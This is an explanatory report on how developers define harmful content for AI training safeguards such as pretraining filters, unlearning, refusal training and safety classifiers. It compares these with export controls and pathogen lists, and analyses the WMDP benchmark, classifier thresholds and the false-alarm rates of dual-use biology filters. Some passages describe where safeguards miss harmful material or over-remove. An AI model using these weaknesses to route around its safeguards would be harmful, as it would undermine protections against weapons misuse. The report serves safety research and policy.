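# Deciding Which Content Counts as Harmful in Training-Time AI Safeguards

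## What training-time safeguards are and what older controls on knowledge do

A training-time safeguard is a protection that a developer builds into an artificial intelligence model during training so that the model either lacks some dangerous knowledge or declines to share it. The standard example is knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons. Each safeguard depends on a harm definition, a written statement of which content to treat as harmful. Harm definitions are difficult to write because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, someone designing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may want to read the same paper on how a virus spreads.

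Governments had to decide which knowledge was dangerous decades before AI developers did. They use export controls to restrict what people may send or tell to foreigners, and they oversee dual-use research by reviewing experiments that others could misuse. They did not design either system for language models, but under both they have long experience of defining dangerous knowledge and dealing with the consequences of those definitions.

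### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer collects a huge number of documents, splits them into tokens (words or parts of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The first stage of training, called pretraining, consists almost entirely of repeating this process. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so with enough text the model acquires facts and skills as well as grammar.

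What a model learns from any one document is spread across its weights, so nobody can find and delete that document in the trained model. After pretraining, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples to make it answer questions and behave as they want. They can add safeguards before, during or after these stages, and when they do so affects the consequences of defining harm incorrectly.

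### Four safeguards that need a harm definition

The earliest safeguard is a pretraining filter, a program that removes documents from the text a model first learns from, on the theory that a model cannot repeat what it never read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this theory by training several models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without dual-use biology. The models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The team measured the result with proxy knowledge, safer knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. Their stricter filter relied on a blocklist, a list of words or names that flag a document, and it removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They chose to err towards removing too much in order to miss as little as possible.

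Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained on the harmful material. The developer needs a harm dataset, which contains examples labelled harmful or harmless under the harm definition. One technique, which O'Brien and colleagues ran as a comparison, is circuit breaking. It trains the model to keep its internal activity on harmless text close to what it was before, while pushing its activity on harmful text in an unrelated direction, in the hope of disrupting whatever the model would have done with that text.

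Refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers, then trains the model on both until it generalises to requests it has not seen. The definition of harm determines which group a request belongs to, and a question about how a particular toxin affects the body could plausibly belong to either.

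The fourth safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate program that checks users' requests or the model's answers and flags those it scores as harmful. It runs while people use the model, but the developer defines harm earlier, when training the classifier on labelled examples. The classifier works only where the developer controls access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, as makers of open-weight models do, users can run the model without the classifier.

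Any definition of harm will produce two kinds of error. Over-inclusion means treating harmless or useful content as harmful. For example, a filter meant to remove advice on poisoning people might also remove a leaflet that tells parents which cleaning products to lock away from toddlers. Under-inclusion means letting harmful content through, as when the same filter misses a forum post that gives real poisoning advice but uses nicknames for the substances. Making the filter strict enough to catch the post will usually make it remove more harmless content like the leaflet.

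The consequences of excluding too much depend on the safeguard. If a model refuses a harmless request, the user at least knows that it refused and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A pretraining filter that removes too much leaves a gap in what the model knows, and the user may see only a vague or wrong answer.

### Export controls

Export controls legally require people to get a government's permission before sending certain things abroad. Each government runs its own system, though many coordinate through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use items. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports, and the State Department licenses weapons exports.

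Each system is built around a control list, an official list of items, software or information that need a licence. Most entries describe physical goods in technical terms, but the lists also cover "software" and "technology" related to those goods. The American regulation, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* from DTSA, a Pentagon technology-security office, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, or to carry out several related activities. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

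On that definition, some AI material could itself need a licence. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that algorithms, training data and finished models may all count as software or technology, but that governments differ on when. General-purpose algorithms are mostly not controlled, because they are not specific to any controlled item. Data selected and labelled for a narrow purpose is more likely to be controlled, since the labelling reflects what the finished model is for. SIPRI also warns that controlling every transfer of widely useful data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt.

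Lists of controlled items miss things, so governments add catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items because of their intended use or user. American catch-alls date from the early 1990s. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that they forbid unlicensed exports of any item if the exporter knows it will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who avoids finding out is not excused. Related rules cover what Americans do rather than what they export. An American who helps with a weapons programme anywhere in the world breaks these rules even if all the information involved was already published.

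Export rules can apply to a scientist even when nothing crosses a border. Telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, a guide for laboratories, gives worked examples. A researcher who shares unpublished, proprietary methods for producing a listed pathogen may need a licence. Neither letting the colleague into a high-containment laboratory nor teaching them to operate a controlled machine triggers the rule. Shipping the pathogen itself to a university abroad needs authorisation however open the research is, because the research exemption covers only information and software.

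BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Exporting without a required licence is a crime with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. Offenders can also lose the right to export. Sentences vary a great deal. The annual report lists 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, many of them for gun-running, smuggling and money laundering. One defendant in a case about toxins and chemicals sent to China received five years' probation and 25 hours of community service.

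### Oversight of dual-use research

The second family of rules applies earlier, when scientists plan experiments that would create the knowledge. These rules have traditionally covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. American policies on DURC began in 2012. The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaced them on 20 July 2026 and moved from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

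This policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as increasing its ability to spread, and that could significantly harm society. Work that only might have such a result can still get funding after a review.

Anyone applying for a federal life-science grant must first state in writing whether the proposed work meets the definition. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee with at least five experts weigh the risks against the benefits. If the funding agency is still interested, a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk go to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared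 their work outside the definition, to discourage false declarations.

The duty continues once the work is under way. A scientist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report such research can lose their current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones. The U.S. Government only gives advice on publication, saying that journal editors "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous work.

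The policy binds only institutions that take federal money. Others are only strongly encouraged to follow it, whereas export law binds everyone. The policy also excludes nearly all purely computational research, including building biological AI models, unless a listed foreign country or institution takes part. The ban therefore does not cover a company that trains a language model on virology papers. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

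The new system is still incomplete. The National Institutes of Health's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all previously flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described researchers as waiting for that guidance. Some microbiologists also object to the policy itself. The American Society for Microbiology argued that its categories are so broad that shutting the work down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Scientists make a similar complaint about filters, that they cover too much.

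### One transfer or a whole collection

In both older systems, an official ordinarily decides one case at a time, after an exporter names an item and a recipient or a scientist describes a project. The answer can change later. BIS reports that in 2025 it withdrew an arrangement that had let chipmaking equipment reach certain foreign-owned factories in China without individual licences, and that it repealed a ban on firearms exports to 36 countries.

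A control on AI models themselves went through the same cycle in weeks. On 12 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disabled access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traced it to the 2018 export control statute, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used that power against particular buyers of chips in China, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) stressed that the order was also new in covering the mere use of a model. The government lifted the order after several weeks, according to CEPA, a policy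 institute. A government can treat the next applicant differently, but it cannot recall information that a recipient has already read.

Pretraining filters sort far more material than older controls do. Modern collections hold at least hundreds of millions of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues completed a filtering run in about a day and a half on 80 processors. At their stricter filter's removal rate, a collection of a hundred million documents would lose more than eight million, far too many for any staff of experts to read first. A licensing officer can ask who wants the information and why, and catch-all controls depend on the answer, but a filter's decisions are based only on the text. Those decisions apply to every later user of the model, from vaccine researchers to would-be attackers.

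Mistakes in filtering training data are also harder to correct than mistakes in export licensing. A refused exporter knows about the refusal, but the author of a deleted paper almost certainly doesn't know about the deletion. An agency can reverse a licensing decision, whereas a developer who wants to restore the paper to a finished model has to train the model further on the missing material or start again. With an open-weight model, even that fixes only the new version, because the copies people have already downloaded stay as they are. Developers can revise refusal training and safety classifiers without repeating pretraining, so filters differ most from licensing and most need the right definition of harm from the start.

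People who accept that some boundary is necessary disagree about where to put it. Some would exclude whole fields of hazardous science from training. Others would grade content by the danger it poses and license access to the most dangerous material, and a third group would leave published knowledge in. The choice depends on four disputed questions: whether removing content removes the capability, how much an overly broad boundary would harm science, whether the lists can be public, and who should set the categories, revise them and hear appeals.

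## How a written definition becomes a filter

Before a pretraining filter can apply a written definition of harm, people have to turn the definition into a harm dataset, use that dataset to build a classifier that scores documents, and choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. Each step affects which documents the filter removes, so the boundary it enforces can differ from the one in the written definition.

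Two teams described their steps in some detail in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues described how they built their biology filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described how they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from a training collection and trained new models on the rest.

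### Writing the definition

Anthropic wrote its definition as a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The company had developed this format for its safety classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives a short example about chemical weapons. The harmful half lists acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless half lists common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues call the harmless half essential for keeping a classifier from blocking too much, since a classifier learns the boundary between the categories from the two lists together.

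A constitution is easy to revise, because developers can edit a category and generate new training examples from it. It also lets a reader check what the classifier is supposed to do. But short rules leave it unclear how to classify many documents. For example, a rule against "purifying restricted chemicals" doesn't settle whether to filter a textbook chapter on purification in general or a newspaper story about a police raid on an illegal laboratory.

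In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) offer a way to handle the newspaper story by sorting web pages into three classes instead of two. "Toxic" pages promote a harm or give instructions for it. "Topical" pages discuss it, as news reports, medical advice and academic studies do, and "Safe" pages have nothing to do with it. The team applied these classes to hate and violence, misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm, and had a language model label three million pages from three widely used web collections. In two of the collections, C4 and FineWeb, Topical pages outnumbered Toxic ones by roughly three to one (6.8% against 2.1%, and 10.6% against 3.9%). A filter that removed pages by subject alone would therefore remove about three useful pages from these collections for each harmful one.

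The distinction is less useful for dangerous science because it depends on intent. A virology methods paper doesn't promote harm and may be meant to help cure a disease, yet it could be more useful to an attacker than a forum post full of threats. A CBRN definition has to depend on what a reader could do with the text, which is much harder to judge than tone.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer filtered the model's training data for sexual content and personal information but left detection of individual harms for later.

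### The WMDP benchmark

Both August 2025 teams needed concrete examples of dangerous knowledge to go with their definitions, and took them from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. A model that answers them well may know things that would help someone plan an attack. Developers therefore want a safeguard to lower a model's WMDP score without lowering its scores on other tests.

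Academics and technical consultants chose the topics. The project's senior authors came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that produces training data. For biology, the team described the stages of an attack, from planning through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it. The team then consulted outside biosecurity experts and selected topics for most of these stages.

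One of the contestable choices was to include viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells. Scientists use them for gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledged this benefit but judged that giving the public wide access to information about vectors would bring little value and could do harm. Vector research accounts for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions, so more than a fifth of the biology test depends on that judgement.

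The WMDP questions test proxy knowledge because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three zones. Green is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, red is instructions for making a weapon, and yellow, between them, includes expert-level virology. All the questions come from the yellow zone, and each covers something that leads to red-zone knowledge, is close to it or is part of it. The team expected a safeguard that removed the yellow knowledge to remove much of the red as well. A filter that follows WMDP's boundary therefore deliberately removes material that Li and colleagues considered safe enough to publish.

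The team reached that view after several checks. It dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question. With help from outside lawyers, the team also assessed whether publication would comply with American export rules for dual-use items and weapons. Export-control law thus limited what the benchmark could contain, but it did not set out what a model should be allowed to learn.

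The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them to test the proxy. Two models scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that yellow-zone knowledge tracks more dangerous knowledge, but the evidence is limited because it comes from two models, one unlearning method and questions from a single project.

WMDP also comes with a biology harm dataset of scientific papers. The "forget" set includes the papers that the question writers used. The "retain" set samples general biology, excluding the forget papers and anything that matches keywords for the WMDP topics. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the forget set and 66,360 in the retain set. The "forget" label already changes the boundary of what counts as harmful, because the experts had judged short questions and the label applies to whole papers,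 including their introductions, statistics and discussions of treatment.

Li and colleagues did not recommend removing everything they measured. They did not apply unlearning to the chemistry topics, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They also warned that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

### Labelling the examples

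Anthropic produces training examples from a constitution using a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer requests without refusing harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues describe how this model writes questions that span the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translates and paraphrases the results to add variety. No one has to label the examples individually, but the dataset covers only the cases a model generates from the rules.

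Chen and colleagues also needed labeled documents to test their classifiers and had none, so they generated them with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The documents that counted as harmless were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those that counted as harmful were answers to WMDP questions from a helpful-only version of the same model.

O'Brien and colleagues began with the forget and retain papers. They worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in other formats, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. They instructed it to mark borderline texts as harmful and to lean toward that label for technical texts about COVID.

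*ConceptGuard* (2026), an unlearning benchmark that covers dual-use concepts, excludes borderline cases rather than labelling them harmful. Its annotators could accept a proposed concept, reject it or mark it "Unclear", and the team discarded any that remained unclear after discussion. Labelling every doubtful text harmful widens the harmful category, while discarding doubtful examples removes the hardest cases from a dataset. A classifier will probably look more accurate on such a dataset than it will on the web, where those cases remain.

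### How Anthropic chose a classifier

With a definition and a test set in hand, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a document.

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, estimates whether the text is harmful | Moderate |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the constitution and flags text that violates it | High |
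| Holdout loss | One model specialises in harmful CBRN text; a document is suspect if that model predicts it much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| FastText | A simple statistical model looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words | Very low |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items occur | Lowest |

They ranked the methods by F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

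F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging almost everything or almost nothing. For example, a classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64. The team left the named-entity list out of this ranking because it covers only a few specific harms. The prompted classifier came first with 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94.

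The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier ranked highest but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. The team therefore scanned everything with the small fine-tuned classifier and, in one variant, used the prompted classifier as a second step. This combination did worse than the small classifier alone. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text, although the filter was meant to lower that score. The prompted classifier never filtered the collection alone, so the experiment does not show how well it would have done.

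Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the test documents were synthetic and differed from real web pages. A model's answer to an exam question is short and keeps to one subject, whereas a real document may be a long report with only two relevant paragraphs. The second is that Sonnet had written the test documents it was grading, which may have made them unusually easy for it. A lead of 0.02 on such a test is therefore weak evidence of which classifier would do better on the web.

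The other suggested reason is that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn distinctions from many labelled examples. Results from Mendu and colleagues support this. They refined a detailed prompt for finding Toxic pages until it worked well on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.83. The same prompt gave very different results on other models, scoring 0.64 on Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 on Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 on a version of DeepSeek's R1, which caught only 3% of the Toxic pages. Newer models may follow long instructions more consistently.

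Fine-tuning does not remove this problem, because a classifier also learns the mistakes in its labels. Mendu and colleagues used their prompt to label 258,000 pages, then trained a smaller classifier on them. Most of the classifier's false alarms were pages that only reported hateful or violent incidents, which their third class is meant to protect. The prompt had made the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone and reported their main result at a threshold of 0.939. At that threshold, the models lost some of their WMDP performance but showed no significant drop on the harmless tests. They also read a sample of flagged documents and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This check can reveal false alarms but not harmful documents that the classifier missed.

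### How O'Brien and colleagues built theirs

The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a blocklist, which takes little compute to run. To build it, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract from 15,231 of the forget papers scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to classify whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they counted how often each term appeared in the forget papers and in the general biology papers, and kept the 6,178 terms with at least 40% of those occurrences in the forget papers.

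A 40% cut-off admits terms that are more common in harmless papers than in harmful ones. A published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", all common terms in medical research. WMDP selected topics for their role in an attack, but the list of terms covers much of the language of virology and immunology.

The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. The strong filter used only this step and removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. The weaker filters sent flagged documents to a second classifier, ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. This classifier could clear flagged documents but did not check the rest, so it could reduce over-inclusion but not under-inclusion.

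*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, observes that keyword filters are better suited to removing particular facts or events, while model-based filters can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. ModernBERT reads long documents in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold, so a long review article has more chances to be removed than a short note. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, but still calls classifier-based filtering hard to get right for dual-use information.

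The choice of threshold made a large difference to how much was removed. O'Brien and colleagues set ModernBERT's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a very low harm score was enough to remove a document. In the last part of training, which used more scientific text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding ModernBERT at 0.0105 reduced this to 4.96%, and raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%. In the main stage, the 0.5 version removed 0.94% of documents, or about 3.9 million, roughly a ninth of what the strong filter removed. The definition was the same at both thresholds, and the team say they did little tuning of the threshold.

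O'Brien and colleagues explain that, for their definition, they simply took WMDP's biology questions as the target. On the problem of drawing a precise line around dual-use content, they write, "We do not confront this challenge here". Elsewhere they give their reasons for the choice: biological risk is a common worry, unlearning researchers already use WMDP, and proxy knowledge is safe enough to discuss fairly openly.

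WMDP supplied the blocklist terms, many of the classifier's labels and the test for the finished models. Anthropic also used it to test both its classifiers and its models. A low WMDP score after filtering therefore shows that a filter has followed WMDP's boundary, but not that the boundary is in the right place. *No Safe Dose* (2026) similarly notes that an image model's training set with "0%" unsafe images has none only according to the classifier that filtered it.

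*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) still uses the boundary, relying on the WMDP questions and the biology forget papers for its hazardous material. It proposes an alternative to removal in which a model keeps hazardous knowledge but gives it only after a special marker that users cannot type.

### Why most removed documents may be harmless

A filter's precision depends on the documents it screens as well as on the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on two test sets. Its precision was 58% on WMDP's own documents. When they added web documents that Llama had labelled, precision fell to 44% because the same list had more harmless text to flag by mistake. It still caught 98% of the harmful documents.

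The effect could be far larger across the whole web, because dangerous documents are probably very rare. As a made-up example, suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Removed | 95,000 | 9,999,000 |
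| Kept | 5,000 | 989,901,000 |

The filter removes about 10 million harmless documents to catch 95,000 harmful ones, so fewer than 1% of the documents it removes are harmful. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, it would still score an excellent 0.97 on F1, the usual measure, which is higher than either of Anthropic's scores. On the full collection, its F1 would be about 0.02. For even half of the removed documents to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

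A two-stage filter adds a second classifier to reduce the number of harmless documents removed. If the second classifier has the same error rates as the first, reviews everything the first one flagged, and makes unrelated mistakes, that number drops from 10 million to about 100,000. Nearly half of all removed documents are then harmful, but the number of harmful documents missed almost doubles, from 5,000 to 9,750. Real classifiers would gain less, because their mistakes are related. For example, a blocklist and a classifier trained on the papers that supplied the list are both likely to wrongly flag a public-health report full of virus names.

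Nobody knows the true figures for either project's collection. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been a major task, but they believe the rate of false alarms is probably high. The false alarms will not be spread evenly, because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on documents that resemble the harmful ones. In the invented example, the 10 million false alarms are 1% of the collection. If they all came from a field with 20 million documents, the filter would remove half of that field's documents.

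## Named lists versus definitions by effect

A harm definition can be a named list of dangerous things, with entries such as "Lassa fever virus". It can also be a definition by effect, which describes them by what they do or what someone could do with them, such as "research that makes a virus spread more easily". Governments have used both for decades to control pathogens, chemicals and machinery, and developers who write harm definitions face many of the same trade-offs.

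### What a list entry looks like

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal oversight. The health department's part of the list is in the federal code of regulations, and the online version, eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, had 36 entries in August 2026. Most are only names, such as "Ricin". An asterisk marks the nine entries that carry extra requirements. A few entries are longer, such as the one for the 1918 pandemic flu, which covers only reconstructed forms that can replicate.

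The regulation's list of names is shorter than the clauses that widen and narrow it. Some clauses add genetically modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Others exclude listed agents that are dead or still in their natural environment, small quantities of most listed toxins, and toxins found in food or clinical samples. A laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded, but the restrictions return if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

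The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, has a longer list. Its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names 103 viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins. Some entries give an older name in brackets because biologists sometimes rename organisms. The entry for bird flu covers only strains that animal-health authorities define as highly pathogenic. Vaccines are exempt, and an exporter needs a licence for a pathogen only if it is an isolated live culture or is in material that someone has deliberately contaminated.

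For chemicals, the main lists are the three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for adding a chemical, which include its past use as a weapon, its toxicity, and how much legitimate industry needs it. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 can include chemicals made in large commercial quantities.

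One entry in the schedules can cover a whole family of chemicals by giving a core structure and the chemical groups that may be attached to it. Every possible combination counts unless the entry exempts it. The OPCW explains that related structures tend to have similar effects, so grouping them covers substances that nobody has listed individually.

### The case for names

Defenders of lists say that non-experts can apply them. A customs officer who knows no chemistry cannot tell from a structural formula whether a substance belongs to a controlled family, but can look up its registry number in OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024), which indexes 2,236 chemicals that governments have declared under the treaty. Experts have already worked out which substances the family entries cover, so the officer doesn't have to.

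Lists also make it easier to treat similar cases the same way. Two officers with the same list and the same drum of chemicals should reach the same answer, and an exporter can predict it before shipping. The American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has pursued this for years. In *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), the bureau planned to make its control list more "positive", with entries that describe items by objective parameters.

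The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to exempt parts too trivial to matter. According to its *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), officials avoided the word "insignificant" because it was subjective. They instead listed screws, bolts, rivets, washers and similar items, and exempted them whatever their material and whatever product they go into. The list is a little unfair to exporters of other trivial parts, who cannot use that exemption, but it avoids arguments about what "insignificant" means.

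Named lists have the same advantages in a pretraining filter. Two developers who apply the same blocklist to the same collection will remove the same documents, and either can point to the words that caused each removal. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist can be checked this way. Their second classifier gives only a score, so a scientist would learn very little about why a paper scored 0.02.

### What names miss and what they catch by accident

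A list covers only what its writers thought of. The 2012 American policy on dual-use research applied to 15 agents and toxins, none of them a coronavirus, so coronavirus research fell outside it however dangerous the experiment. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had gaps too. New entries in Schedule 1 took effect on 7 June 2020, more than 20 years after the treaty came into force (OPCW, 2020). Entries for whole families and clauses on modified organisms reduce the problem, but they extend a list only to relatives of things already on it.

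Lists with similar purposes also disagree. The Australia Group's list includes the rabies and yellow fever viruses, but the American health department's list includes neither. The difference is reasonable, because the first list governs exports and the second governs what laboratories hold. But a developer building a filter would get quite different results depending on which list they used.

The more serious problem for filters is that dangerous organisms are also common causes of disease, and most writing about them covers prevention or treatment. The Australia Group's list includes the bacteria that cause cholera and typhoid, as well as aflatoxins, mould poisons that food inspectors look for in nuts and grain. A filter that removed every document containing a listed name would remove travel clinics' advice on yellow fever jabs and much food-safety guidance. The group also keeps a warning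 list that includes the tetanus bacterium. It acknowledges that this organism is ubiquitous but advises caution because weapons programmes have acquired it.

The exclusions prevent most of these problems for people who use the lists as intended. A hospital can treat a cholera patient, and a company can ship a vaccine. But the exclusions depend on physical facts, such as whether a culture is alive or how many milligrams of toxin a laboratory holds, and these facts don't apply to a web page. A developer who turns a control list into a blocklist therefore keeps the names but loses the exclusions. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has a similar fault, because it includes "inactivated vaccine" even though the Australia Group exempts such vaccines.

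A defender of lists could answer that only crude lists have these faults. List writers could exempt common phrases from public-health writing, or require several technical terms before removing anything. Both changes would help with leaflets and news, but less with medical research, where doctors and attackers would look up many of the same technical terms.

### The case for effects

People who prefer definitions by effect start from the purpose of the rule. With smallpox, for example, the concern is what someone could do with certain knowledge about it. A rule that describes the harm applies to organisms and techniques that do not exist yet, and does not cover the many harmless documents that mention a dangerous name. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach in its main definition. The OPCW defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently injure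 people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. A tank of chlorine can therefore be a weapon or an ordinary industrial supply.

The best-known definition by effect in biology appears in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), since superseded. It defined dual-use research of concern as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with serious and widespread consequences. The word "directly" excluded most basic biology, which could contribute to a weapon only after much more work.

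The government asked agencies to apply that definition only to projects that met two other conditions. Reviewers first identified projects that involved any of the 15 listed agents and toxins. Among those, they looked for work in seven categories of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or changing which species it infects. The category on disrupting immunity applied only where the work had no clinical or agricultural justification, so reviewers had to consider the reason for an experiment as well as its result.

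Export controls on technology use a narrower test of effect. An entry for a product also covers information "required" to make it, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. Its example is a product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production techniques A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are "required" technology, so the control does not cover A, B and C, although the manufacturer uses them too.

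Li and colleagues did nearly the opposite with WMDP, targeting yellow-zone knowledge to remove red-zone knowledge. In the export example, their approach would restrict A, B and C to keep people from D and E. Export officials can use the narrower test because a licensing decision can cover exactly the technique in question. Developers can't be so precise if they are unsure which documents teach the last step, or if they consider that step too sensitive to describe to the people building a filter.

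The example also depends on the entry having a performance figure, and the test is broader for entries without one. The bureau's notes discuss an entry for aircraft specially designed "for military use", where any technology peculiar to making such aircraft counts, regardless of its significance. A virology paper has no obvious equivalent of the 400 MHz figure.

Many entries cover parts and software only if they are "specially designed" for a controlled item. In 2012 the bureau wanted a definition that exporters, prosecutors and juries could all apply without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer". It also wanted to make clear that "specially designed" means more than "capable of use in" a controlled item. The distinction would matter a great deal for training data, because almost any biology text could be used in a weapons programme.

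The bureau calls its two-step solution "catch and release". The definition first catches any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part or program for use in or with a listed item. Six exceptions then release some items, including fasteners, parts that do the same job in an uncontrolled product already in production, and parts developed for general use. For example, the bureau says that an entry on devices that set off explosives electrically doesn't catch a garage door opener, which also sends a coded signal but has a shorter range and simpler coding than such devices usually need.

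The attempt to avoid judging intentions only partly succeeded. Three of the exceptions depend on what the developer knew or had in mind, and an exporter can use them only by proving this with documents from the time, such as marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. The test is also laborious. The bureau warns in its guidance that an exporter may have to go through it three times for one item, once under the weapons rules and twice under the dual-use rules. When the agency published an earlier draft in 2011, many companies complained that it was hard to understand and would cover things they had never regarded as specially designed.

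Bureau officials considered dropping that troublesome definition and listing everything by name. They concluded that writing the lists would take many years and would need the agreement of other governments, whose shared lists use the same phrase. They also worried that a long list of named parts would omit some that the broad phrase had covered, releasing them by accident.

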